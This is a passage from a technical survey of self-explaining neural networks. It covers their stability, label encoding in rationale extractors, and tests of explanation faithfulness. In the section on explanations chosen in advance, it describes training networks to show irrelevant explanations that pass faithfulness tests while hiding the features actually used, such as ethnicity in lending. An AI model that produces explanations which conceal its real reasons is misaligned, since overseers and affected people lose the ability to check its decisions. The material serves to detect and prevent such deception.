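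They were more critical of the explanations. They had difficulty finding an example whose explanation made sense, and such examples were not representative of the rest. This was the four researchers' own judgement, made without a user study, and they say it would be too harsh to call the original results invalid. They also report what seems to be a major bug in the publicly available code, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had not officially released with the paper. Zheng and colleagues used code from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, so the bug may have affected their SENN results if it was the same code. It could not have affected their PrototypeDL results.

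The students attribute much of the problem to SENN's concepts. SENN describes a concept by its highest-scoring training images, but the lowest-scoring ones might suggest a different meaning. One concept can also combine several properties, such as thickness and roundness, and SENN's sparsity term does not stop concepts from overlapping.

Their alternative, DiSENN, learns the concepts with a β-VAE, an autoencoder that represents each image by a range of likely values for every concept instead of a single value. A penalty weighted by β pulls these ranges towards independent standard bell curves, which encourages each concept to capture a separate property. A user can then vary one concept, decode the result and see how the image changes. In the students' examples, one concept changed the width of a digit and another its angle. Some concepts still overlapped, and the students concluded that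 progress depends on better ways of separating them.

The later *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* argues that the part of the network that computes the concepts must itself be stable. Its model, VaeSENN, uses one autoencoder to capture style, such as the slant of a digit, so that a second can encode mainly information relevant to the label. VaeSENN's accuracy was similar to SENN's for penalties λ between 0.0001 and 1. When the researchers added noise to the concept values and decoded them, VaeSENN produced recognisable digits more often than SENN did, but its concepts were not clearly more diverse.

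The noise test checks whether similar concept values produce similar images. Zheng and colleagues' attack relies on similar images producing different concept values, so VaeSENN could pass the test and still be vulnerable. A follow-up, *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, addresses this problem by penalising the concept encoder's gradient in addition to using SENN's own penalty.

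Zheng and colleagues had similarly suggested limiting how fast the concepts can change with the input, or training on attacked images. Such a limit would complete P3's guarantee, because if the concepts move at most M times as far as the input, and the weights at most L times as far as the concepts, then the weights move at most L × M times as far as the input.

### Recent work on robust concepts

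Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly been on concept bottleneck models. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes attacks that alter the input and others that alter the concept values directly. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, proposes a training penalty that makes the step from concepts to classes harder to attack but doesn't directly stabilise the step from image to concepts.

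Earlier studies disagreed about whether a concept bottleneck makes a network more or less robust. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, attribute the disagreement to the studies testing different kinds of change and using different measures. They used an image generator with an internal layer of named concepts, each on or off. This let them change an image gradually by adding noise to the numbers the generator starts from, or change its content by switching concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. They then compared an ordinary classifier with a concept bottleneck built on the same underlying network.

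When Zhang and colleagues made random changes to bird images, the bottleneck changed its prediction more often than the ordinary classifier at every strength they tested. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference for five switched concepts was statistically significant. On a dataset with ten easily distinguished classes, neither model's predictions changed much. When the researchers searched for the most damaging changes to the bird images, the bottleneck was more robust than the ordinary classifier to changes in the generator's starting numbers but less robust to changes in the concepts. They conclude that a bottleneck changes where a network is sensitive but does not reliably reduce its sensitivity.

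Adding concepts did not reliably help either. In the strongest random test on the ten-class data, 9.29% of predictions changed for a bottleneck with 27 concepts, compared with 9.42% for the ordinary classifier. With 36 concepts, 3.11% changed for the bottleneck and 2.65% for the ordinary classifier.

These experiments mainly measure the stability of predictions, but one result concerns explanations. The distance the bottleneck's own concept values moved tracked changes in its predictions better than the number of concepts switched in the generator did. So when the concept values shift, the decision tends to change too, at least when nobody deliberately holds the label fixed the way Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash did. All the images came from the generator, and the researchers used only those on which both models initially agreed, so the results may differ for real photographs.

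### When an explanation ought to change

Perfect stability may not be desirable near a decision boundary. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that stability can conflict with recourse, which is advice on how to obtain a better decision. For some continuous models, no method of scoring features can both change continuously with the input and always point towards an available improvement.

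For example, suppose a lender approves unsecured loans up to $10,000 and mortgages from $20,000, but refuses amounts in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by at most $6,000. Someone who asks for $12,000 can succeed only by asking for less, so a useful score for the loan amount must be negative. Someone who asks for $18,000 can succeed only by asking for more, so the score must be positive. If the score changes continuously, it must be zero for some amount in between. An applicant who asks for that amount would wrongly conclude that the amount doesn't matter, although changing it would get the loan approved.

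A SENN built from continuous functions has continuous weights, so the theorem applies to it whenever people use the weights as advice. A stronger stability penalty would make the problem worse, because the weight would stay close to zero over a wider range of amounts.

The explanation that a user sees can also change suddenly when no weight does, because SENN normally shows the weights for the predicted class. In a linear classifier with two classes, late payments might have a weight of +6 for refusal and −6 for approval. Two almost identical applicants on opposite sides of the boundary would then see opposite signs for late payments, even though the model is perfectly stable, with the same weights for every applicant. Attacks on explanations usually avoid this by requiring the predicted label to stay the same.

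A low Lipschitz estimate is therefore not always better. Comparing changes in the weights with changes in the network's slopes would be more informative. In the sine example, the slope is zero everywhere, so the changes in the weights are unjustified. For √(x₁² + x₂²), the weights and the slopes change together, so a constant explanation would be wrong.

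## Can an explanation carry the answer without showing the reason?

Stability and local correctness both concern small changes to the input. An explanation can have both properties and still leave out the evidence that determined the network's answer. In networks that select part of the input, this happens when the choice of part signals the answer.

Suppose a lender's extractor reads an applicant's whole file and passes a single fact to the classifier. If the file points to refusal, it passes the number of years in the present job. Otherwise, it passes the size of the loan. The classifier can then ignore the values and decide based on which fact it receives. Its decisions may be excellent, but an applicant refused because of late payments will read only that the decision depended on years in the job.

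This is label encoding. The classifier in the example never received the late payments, so the argument that a classifier cannot use what it never received still holds. But the extractor's choice depended on the late payments, and the classifier received that choice along with the selected value. A choice can carry a lot of information. The choice of one pixel from a 784-pixel image can distinguish 784 cases, and a network that recognises digits needs to distinguish only ten. The usual training loss doesn't discourage label encoding, because it rewards correct predictions and small selections, and label encoding achieves both.

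### Punctuation and colour words

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, described this problem in text networks like the one by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola. In their simplest example, an extractor selects the first word of every text in one class and the last word of every text in the other. The classifier can then predict the class perfectly from the word's position. An extractor could also select full stops for positive reviews and commas for negative ones.

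To look for the problem in practice, Yu and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' network to judge a beer's appearance from a few words of each review. It tended to select colour words, such as "dark-brown/black color", and to pass over phrases like "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the extractor could use some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. This evidence is indirect, since colour can be a real reason for liking how a beer looks. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for the full text, and Yu and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the colour code failed to generalise to new reviews.

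Their remedy is a second classifier, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the extractor left out. The extractor's loss then includes the penalty

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0),

where L_p is the classifier's loss on the selected words, L_c is the complement predictor's loss on the remaining words, and h is a margin. With L_p = 0.3, L_c = 0.4 and h = 0.5, the penalty is 0.4, and it disappears once L_c reaches 0.8. If the selected words are only a code, the real evidence is still among the remaining words. The complement predictor then does well, L_c is low and the penalty is high.

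Yu and colleagues also built an "introspective" extractor, which predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to select words. This improves accuracy but makes it easier to encode the label in the choice of words. The table shows results on beer reviews, with about eight words selected from each. A classifier that read the full text was 87.1% accurate, and guessing would give about 50%.

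| Accuracy (%) | From the selected words | From the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Lei and colleagues' extractor | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| The same with the complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Introspective extractor | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| The same with the complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The introspective extractor gives the clearest evidence of encoding. Its classifier did almost as well as one that read the full text, yet removing the selected words did less damage than removing random ones. The selected words therefore seem to contain little evidence about the beer, and much of the accuracy probably came from which words the extractor selected.

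The complement predictor reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, since the remaining words still allowed 73.6% accuracy. Two people guessing the sentiment from the remaining words were right 58.0% of the time for the introspective extractor with the complement predictor, compared with 63.5% for Lei and colleagues' extractor.

### One feature is enough

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that encoding can be the best solution to the training problem. They consider extractors and classifiers trained together, as in L2X and INVASE, with a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. If the input determines the class exactly and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature.

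The proof constructs the code by having the extractor select feature 1 for class 1, feature 2 for class 2 and so on, so the classifier can read the class from the position of the selected feature. Suppose the genuine evidence for a digit takes 20 pixels and each selected pixel adds 0.01 to the loss. Showing the evidence adds 0.20, while using the code adds 0.01. Both allow perfect predictions, so the code has the lower loss. When the labels are noisy, a selection can encode class probabilities instead. Twenty features have more than a million possible selections, and each can stand for a different list of probabilities.

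A less obvious failure involves features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart help predict whether the patient will die. If the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An extractor can read the troponin value and pass on only the relevant image. The classifier can then infer the test result from the type of image it receives, so the explanation omits troponin. A doctor would see nothing wrong with the explanation, because the image is relevant. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution leaves such features out whenever each branch, here a normal or abnormal test, uses a different set of features.

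*Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that L2X and INVASE can also leak information when the output depends only on the range in which a feature falls, such as whether it is negative.

These proofs describe the best possible solution, which training may not find. Jethani and colleagues therefore tested the methods on synthetic data with eleven features, where the sign of the last feature controlled which of the others determined the label. The last feature always mattered, but L2X selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and INVASE in 38% to 47%. INVASE probably selected it at all because training was incomplete, and L2X sometimes had room for it because it must select a fixed number of features.

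### Classifiers trained on random subsets

Jethani and colleagues detect encoding with EVAL-X, a separate classifier that they train on inputs where each feature has a 50% chance of being present. Because the masking is random, the positions of the remaining features carry no information about the label, so the classifier has to learn from their values. They then give it the extractor's selections. If it predicts much worse than the extractor's own classifier, the selections may contain a code.

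The same idea can also prevent encoding. In REAL-X, the network's own classifier trains on random subsets of the input features, and the extractor learns to select a few features that let this classifier predict well. The classifier never trains on the extractor's selections, so it cannot learn a code from them. Jethani and colleagues isolated the effect of this change by building BASE-X, which resembles REAL-X except that its extractor and classifier train together.

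| Accuracy on handwritten digits (%) | Network's own classifier | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X achieved 96.0% accuracy while selecting a single pixel. One pixel cannot contain that much evidence about a digit, and EVAL-X did little better than guessing from it, so this is a very clear case of encoding. The INVASE result is harder to interpret because INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, so its selection could encode little about the answer. Its low score may partly reflect a weakness of EVAL-X, which was trained with random masks that keep about half of the 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 300. When an extractor selects only a handful, EVAL-X has to extrapolate far beyond its training inputs.

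The medical experiment used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them from patients with an enlarged heart. Radiologists diagnose the condition by comparing the heart's width with the chest's. A network that saw the full image was 78% accurate, and all four selecting networks reached at least 73%. But on the regions that L2X, INVASE and BASE-X selected, EVAL-X was 52% to 54% accurate, which is close to guessing. EVAL-X did better on REAL-X's selections, which followed the edges of the heart.

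Two radiologists then ranked the four explanations for each of 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. This is good evidence that REAL-X selects regions with diagnostic information, but it does not show that the network uses them as a radiologist would. On the synthetic data, REAL-X selected the deciding feature every time, while BASE-X did so in 25% to 35% of cases. Joint training therefore seems to be the main cause of the problem in these experiments.

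### A green node or a violet node

Azzolin and colleagues proved that several self-explaining graph networks, including GSAT, can also encode the label. In their example, each graph has up to 100 red and blue nodes connected at random, plus one green node and one violet node with no connections. The label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise.

| Graph | Explanation | Prediction |
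|---|---|---|
| 30 blue, 20 red, 1 green, 1 violet | the violet node | 1 |
| 20 blue, 30 red, 1 green, 1 violet | the green node | 0 |

The extractor compares the numbers of red and blue nodes and selects a violet or green node accordingly, so the classifier only has to recognise the colour. Every prediction is correct, but no explanation contains a red or blue node. The explanations are unfaithful because every graph contains both a green and a violet node, so a network that relied only on those nodes could only guess. Swapping violet and green produces another network that is always correct but gives the opposite explanation for every graph.

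Their Theorem 1 makes the following assumptions:

- The graph determines its label exactly.
- For each class there is a designated node that appears in every graph of the dataset, whatever that graph's label.
- The extractor is hard, which means that each node's score is either 1 or a fixed baseline.
- The explanation contains at least one node.

Under these assumptions, five designs (GSAT, LRI, GMT-lin, CAL and SMGNN) can reach the lowest possible expected loss by selecting the designated node for the correct class. The theorem uses node scores, but Azzolin and colleagues state that the analysis also applies to edge scores.

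GSAT's loss shows why. The prediction loss is zero because every prediction is correct. With GSAT's usual baseline of 0.7, the penalty is zero for an unselected node and about 0.36 for a selected one. An explanation needs at least one selected node, so selecting exactly one gives the lowest possible total. Selecting all fifty red and blue nodes in a graph would bring the penalty to about 18 before weighting. Miao, Liu and Li proved that selecting the part of a graph that determines the label can be optimal, but Azzolin and colleagues showed that, for the loss GSAT minimises in practice, an irrelevant node can do at least as well.

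Few real datasets contain the same special nodes in every graph, but a more general version of the theorem covers small subgraphs that appear in only some graphs. The extractor has to divide these subgraphs into separate groups, one per class, so that every graph contains at least one from its own class's group. If the subgraphs are no larger than the genuine explanation, using them to encode the class gives a loss no higher than showing it would.

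The theorem establishes only that encoding is among the best solutions. Training might not find it, although Azzolin and colleagues also observed such explanations after ordinary training. The theorem doesn't cover DIR and SUNNY, which keep a fixed proportion of the nodes, so they usually can't shrink the explanation to one node. It also doesn't cover graph networks that extract no subgraph, such as those that compare a graph with prototypes, those that add up separate functions of its features, and the B-cos graph networks of Groß, Solanki and Wolf.

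### Explanations chosen in advance

Someone who controls the training could exploit this freedom deliberately. Azzolin and colleagues tested whether networks could learn to display irrelevant explanations chosen beforehand. They used GSAT, DIR and SMGNN on four datasets, for a total of twelve settings. The chosen explanations were green or violet nodes for the coloured graphs, background patches for images of digits, carbon or hydrogen atoms for molecules that may cause mutations, and a comma or full stop for short texts classified by sentiment.

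In eleven settings, the overlap between the networks' explanations and the chosen ones, measured by F1 score, was at least 92%. The exception was SMGNN on the sentiment data, where the overlap was about 59%. That test set includes texts unlike the training texts. On validation texts that resembled the training texts, the overlap was 96.5%.

Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. On the digits, it rose from 89.9% to 95.3% for SMGNN and from 41.8% to 94.7% for DIR. Learning to signal the answer may therefore sometimes be easier than learning to select good evidence. The result for DIR also shows that a design can be manipulated even when the theorem does not cover it.

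In another experiment, the networks' explanations closely matched what people expected, but the networks also relied on attributes that the explanations omitted. A lender could in principle show applicants a sensible list of financial facts while the extractor also used their ethnicity. Comparing the explanations with an expert's opinion would not reveal this, because it measures only their plausibility.

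### Selecting only the favourable evidence

REAL-X prevents the classifier from learning a code, but its extractor still reads the whole input before it selects anything. Suppose an applicant has a steady income, a long time in the job, three late payments and high debt, and the extractor infers that the correct label is approval. It can then select only the income and the time in the job, and a classifier trained on random subsets will predict approval from their values, without any code. Both facts are real evidence for approval, but the explanation omits the late payments and the debt, and doesn't show that the extractor took them into account.

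*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the problem of a dominant selector. Training rewards words that lead the classifier to a label the network has already computed, but those words may not reflect how the network computed it.

Oosterhuis and colleagues define the problem in a way that covers both codes and one-sided evidence. A selection has label leakage if knowing which features the extractor chose changes the probability of the label, even when the values of those features are already known. It has feature leakage if the same knowledge changes the probabilities of the unselected values. In their example, two independent features are each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum:

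| x₁ | x₂ | What the classifier receives | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x₂ = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The classifier can predict every label from less than one feature on average. For example, x₁ = 1 alone is consistent with a sum of 1 or 2, but this extractor shows x₁ only when the sum is 2, so the classifier can predict 2.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that there is no leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. The extractor in the table violates this condition because, when x₁ is 1, whether it shows x₁ also depends on the value of x₂.

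They then tested existing methods on a problem with ten binary features, which is small enough to closely estimate the lowest error a selection can achieve without leakage. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and another selecting network, TabNet, all had lower errors than this, so they all leaked. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label was computed from all ten. Because the test gave every method all 1,024 possible inputs, it doesn't show how much REAL-X leaks on realistic data, but it does show that training the classifier on random subsets doesn't always prevent leakage.

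The same applies when a separate classifier only evaluates explanations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that explanations that simply encode the label can achieve the best possible EVAL-X scores. Training a new classifier on the selected features is no safer. *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out that this classifier can learn to read the label from the locations of the removed features.

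Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, also define encoding by whether the label still depends on the selection once the selected values are known. They prove that EVAL-X and two methods based on retraining can each fail to rank explanations without encoding above those with it. Their alternative, STRIPE-X, adds an estimate of how much information about the label the selection itself carries. With it, they found encoding in a language model's explanations of the sentiment of film reviews, even though the prompt asked for explanations without it, so joint training is not the only cause of encoding.

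Azzolin and colleagues note another difficulty with graphs. If a graph has 30 blue and 20 red nodes, randomly removing nodes might leave 12 blue and 14 red. The result looks like an ordinary red-majority graph but would keep its blue-majority label, so the classifier would be trained on contradictory examples.

### Choosing features without seeing the rest

The condition that Oosterhuis and colleagues derived leads to a different kind of extractor. Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), starts with every feature hidden. At each step it either stops or reveals more features, based only on the values already revealed. It can't hide a feature again after revealing it. When it stops, the classifier predicts from all the revealed features.

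For the lender, SUWR would work in steps, like an interview. It might first reveal every applicant's late payments, then reveal debt for applicants with no late payments and income for the others. If it never reveals gender, gender has affected neither the choice of facts nor the decision. This avoids a problem with ordinary hard selection, where an applicant's gender can affect which facts the extractor selects even if gender is not one of them.

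On three synthetic datasets where one feature decided which others mattered, SUWR selected the deciding feature every time. It also predicted better than the other networks that select features. Its areas under the ROC curve were 0.810, 0.816 and 0.896, while the highest areas for the others were 0.792, 0.791 and 0.877. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leakage gives a network more ways to overfit, which would explain why avoiding it helped on new data. On small images of clothing, SUWR was more accurate with six nine-pixel patches than another method was with ten patches that were the same for every image.

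To keep this guarantee, SUWR must make its first choice without seeing any of the input, so it cannot begin with the most informative part of a particular image. If it may reveal only one feature and all combinations of values are possible, its choice cannot depend on the input at all. It must also rerun the extractor at every step, which could be slow for a long document or a large image. On the coloured graphs, it would have to reveal at least half of the red and blue nodes before it could be certain of the majority. Such an explanation is long, but the length is appropriate because the task depends on counting.

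### Checking what the extractor leaves out

Complement predictors require the unselected part of the input to contain little evidence. Azzolin and colleagues object that this makes explanations longer by pushing the extractor to include redundant features and features that merely correlate with the label. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* describes the complement predictor as only a partial solution to the problem of a dominant selector.

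In the coloured graphs, a selection can satisfy the check and still mislead. If a graph has 30 blue and 20 red nodes, the extractor could select ten blue ones. The complement predictor would then receive 20 of each colour and could do no better than chance. The explanation would contain only the ten blue nodes, although the network had to count both colours to determine how many to select.

Other work on extracting explanations from text changes how the models are trained. One proposal from 2022 has the extractor and classifier share an encoder, but Azzolin and colleagues reply that GSAT already does this and can still produce irrelevant explanations. Liu and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 in which an adversary searches the whole input for features that suggest a randomly chosen class, and the classifier learns to be as uncertain as possible about the adversary's selections. A comma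 that signals "negative" only because the extractor and classifier have learned to use it that way would then lose its effect.

Liu and colleagues' method assumes that genuine evidence for a class is more common in examples of that class. This is reasonable for words like "superb", but Azzolin and colleagues argue that it can fail for graphs. A graph with a blue majority can contain any number of red nodes, as long as it has more blue ones.

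### Weighted sums and trained sufficiency

SENN has no extractor, but the network that computes its relevance scores also reads the whole input. Jethani and colleagues warn that when a model outputs linear coefficients for each input, it can encode the answer in them. The classifier doesn't need to learn a code, because the coefficients feed directly into the sum that produces the output.

Suppose one of the lender's concepts is "application form complete", which is 1 for every applicant. The network could give this concept a weight of 10 for bad risks and 0 for good ones, and set all other weights to zero. It would classify everyone correctly, but the explanation for each refusal would attribute all 10 points to the completed form. The form plays the same role as the violet node.

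SENN's stability penalty discourages this only in some cases. The concept never changes, so its Jacobian is zero and the penalty equals the size of the network's slope. If the score rises gradually from good risks to bad ones, the penalty is positive. But the score could be 10 around every bad risk in the training data and 0 around every good one, and change only in between, where there are no applicants. The penalty would then be zero at every training input. The weights would be stable and locally correct, but the explanation would still omit the late payments.

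Real training may not produce such an extreme case. The closest observed example is the altered 9 in Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash's attack, where the weights seem to have carried much of the answer.

A network trained to select sufficient features can have the same problem if training replaces all the other features with a blank. It could select a different word position for each class and learn to recognise the class by which position is not blank. Replacing the other words with random ones makes this harder.

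Q-SENN and Steerling-8B use the same weights for every input, so their weights cannot encode anything about a particular case. Any hidden information has to be in the concept values or, in Steerling-8B, the residual.

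## Can tests tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one?

A network that encodes its answer in its explanations can be very accurate, and its explanations can look sensible. Detecting this encoding therefore requires comparing the explanations with the network's behaviour. Most tests change something and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies, so their results depend on what they change.

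### SENN's own test

To test whether SENN's relevance scores indicate true importance, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed concepts by setting their weights θᵢ to zero. They measured how much the probability of the predicted class dropped and correlated these drops with the relevance scores. They consider this more reliable than removing features from an ordinary image classifier, which requires painting over pixels with black or an average colour.

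They ran the test on MNIST with learned concepts and on several datasets from the UCI repository, a collection of mostly small datasets, where they compared SENN with LIME and SHAP. The paper plots the correlations but doesn't give their values in the text. It reports that SENN has an advantage on the measures the paper proposes.

Even a very high correlation would be weak evidence, because setting θᵢ to zero lowers the sum by exactly θᵢhᵢ. The earlier function f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂, for example, has weights 2 and 3x₁ and outputs 5 at (1, 1).

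| Feature | Relevance score | Drop when its weight is set to 0 | Drop when the feature is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| x₂ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Setting x₁ to zero removes both terms, but setting the first weight to zero removes only the first, because the second weight still depends on x₁. SENN's test gives a correlation of 1 between scores and drops. The correlation is −1 with the drops in the last column, because the feature with the lower score has the larger effect.

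The test also cannot distinguish between the three explanations for the applicant with one bankruptcy and two late payments. The weights (1.2, 2.4), (6, 0) and (−4, 5) all have a correlation of 1, although at most one of them correctly predicts the effect of one fewer late payment.

The test is not completely circular, because the correlation can fall below 1. The network converts its sums into probabilities, and the drop depends on the concept's value as well as its weight. But neither effect shows whether the weights describe how the network reached its answer. Testing that requires changing the input and letting the network recompute its weights.

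### Changing the input

Researchers have developed many sufficiency and necessity tests for graphs, which Azzolin and colleagues group by the kind of change.

| Kind of change | Sufficiency test | Necessity test |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything at once | Fid−: delete all but the explanation | Fid+: delete the explanation |
| Delete some edges at random | RFid−: outside the explanation | RFid+ and Nec: inside the explanation |
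| Swap | Suf: replace the rest with the rest of another graph | none |

The altered graphs, like masked images, may not resemble any in the training data. If we delete most of a molecule, the remaining atoms may not form a possible molecule. If the prediction then changes, either the deleted atoms mattered or the network responds unpredictably to fragments. A faithful explanation can therefore fail a sufficiency test, and a useless one can pass a necessity test because almost any deletion changes the prediction.

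Comparing the networks' explanations with random ones gives some idea of how large this problem is. Christiansen and colleagues tested GISST and three other self-explaining graph networks on two molecular datasets (BBBP and MUTAG) and two synthetic ones. They gave each network either its own explanation or a random subgraph of the same size, and counted how often the prediction switched between right and wrong. Fewer switches suggest a more sufficient explanation.

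| Changed (%): explanation / random subgraph | BBBP | MUTAG | Ba2Motif | BaMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GISST | 29 / 21 | 31 / 41 | 14 / 32 | 20 / 27 |
| PIGNN+P | 7 / 20 | 26 / 59 | 59 / 50 | 54 / 54 |
| PIGNN+T | 14 / 22 | 40 / 51 | 21 / 57 | 46 / 56 |
| ProtGNN | 14 / 23 | 10 / 18 | not used | not used |

The explanations did better than random subgraphs in 11 of 14 cases, so they usually carry some information about what the network uses. But the results vary greatly between datasets. PIGNN+P has both the best figure in the table, on BBBP, and the worst, on Ba2Motif. The comparison omits ProtGNN on the synthetic data because it classified the graphs poorly.

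Necessity results were weaker, with the explanations outperforming random subgraphs in only seven of the 14 cases. For PIGNN+P on Ba2Motif, deleting the explanation affected 1% of graphs, while deleting a random subgraph affected 50%.

The comparison also shows why a good score can be meaningless by itself. On MUTAG, ProtGNN scored a perfect 0.00 on a measure of how much the predicted probabilities changed, but so did random subgraphs.

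Christiansen and colleagues suggest one possible cause for networks that compare a graph with learned prototypes. The explanation may be faithful to the prototypes, but translating a prototype into particular nodes and edges is inexact.

### Different changes, different rankings

No single change is obviously right, and the choice can affect the score. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) write many of these measures in one general form, as the average change in the output over some distribution of altered graphs. They prove that, for some networks and graphs, replacing one distribution with another can move an explanation's score across the whole range of the measure.

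They also compared three networks on a synthetic dataset. The scores below measure sufficiency, and higher is better.

| | Swap the rest and delete edges | Only delete edges | Swap and delete, using unfamiliar graphs | Only delete, using unfamiliar graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| GSAT | 78 | 84 | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | 85 | 86 |

Any of the three can come first. Some of the gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs, so not every reversal is meaningful. CIGA's move from a clear last place to first is harder to attribute to that variation. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that a bank that certifies its own explanations should have to disclose its test settings. Otherwise it could choose settings that make its explanations look faithful.

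Some necessity tests also fail to penalize an explanation for including irrelevant edges. Suppose a network predicts something about one node in a chain and can only use information from that node's immediate neighbour. One explanation names only the edge to that neighbour, and another names the entire chain. Deleting the edges in either explanation cuts off the neighbour and changes the prediction in the same way, so both get the same score. Deleting each named edge with a fixed probability doesn't help, because the relevant edge is equally likely to be deleted in both cases.

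To fix this, Azzolin and colleagues delete a fixed number of edges. Deleting one edge removes the relevant edge half the time from an explanation with two edges, but only a tenth of the time from one with ten. They tested this by enlarging GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. The RFid+ score rose slightly, from 18 to 21, but the score with a fixed number of deletions fell from 54 to 34, as it should if most of the added edges were irrelevant.

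### Why good tests can disagree

Shanklin and colleagues use a small example to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can contradict one another. A model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests use only each explanation's two highest-ranked features.

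| Relevance scores | Two highest | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1st and 2nd | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2nd and 3rd | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3rd and 4th | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation does best on each test. The scores in the top row exactly predict the effect of removing any one feature, but the two features ranked highest are almost useless on their own, since keeping only those two leaves a score of 1. The first feature matters a lot, but only when combined with others.

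Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight such tests and conclude that they measure different things, rather than the same thing more or less well. A list of features can mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to support it, and the list can be right in one sense and wrong in the other. The choice of test should therefore depend on what people use the explanation for.

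They apply this to the notices in which American lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a method related to SHAP. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 points equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice that lists two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting an error in either the credit history or the use of credit would lower the risk by 4 points, more than correcting an error in either listed reason.

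Ranking each fact by the effect of correcting it alone would solve this case but fail where a penalty applies if either of two facts is present. When both are present, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear important. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a general rule, and say that whoever chooses a test has to justify it for the setting.

This account explains why two sound tests may give conflicting results, but a test can also fail to measure what it is meant to measure. A plainly insufficient explanation may still pass a sufficiency test. To find out how often this happens, researchers need explanations they already know are bad.

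### Explanations known to be unfaithful

In their 2026 paper on label encoding, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to display irrelevant explanations, such as a comma or a background patch. They then ran several tests on these explanations, with up to 50 changes per graph for each test. A sufficiency test rejected an explanation if any change outside it altered the prediction or made the prediction very uncertain. A necessity test rejected an explanation if any change to it left the prediction the same. A perfect test would have rejected nearly all of these explanations.

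The table gives the lowest and highest rejection rates across three networks (GSAT, DIR and SMGNN). The digits are MNIST images converted into graphs whose nodes are small image patches. The CF test randomly shifts the relevance scores inside and outside the explanation.

| Rejected (%) | Coloured graphs | Digits | Molecules | Short texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− (keep only the explanation) | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
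| RFid− (delete edges outside it) | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Suf (swap the rest) | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Fid+ (delete the explanation) | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| CF (shift the scores) | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| EST (the paper's new test) | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

Every older test had a very low rejection rate in at least one case. The reason is visible in the earlier coloured-graph example, where the network displays a violet node for a blue majority and a green node otherwise.

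- Deleting edges has no effect on the number of red and blue nodes, so the prediction stays the same.
- The swap test takes its replacement from a graph with the same label. The new graph therefore has the same majority.
- Keeping only the green node leaves no red and no blue nodes. Blue does not outnumber red, so the network again predicts the label that goes with green.
- Deleting the green node does change the output, because the classifier reads the label from it. A necessity test then counts the green node as a faithful explanation.

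Requiring an explanation to pass both kinds of test doesn't solve the problem either, since the green node passes both Fid− and Fid+. More generally, necessity tests are unsuitable for detecting label encoding because a code is necessary to the classifier that reads it.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

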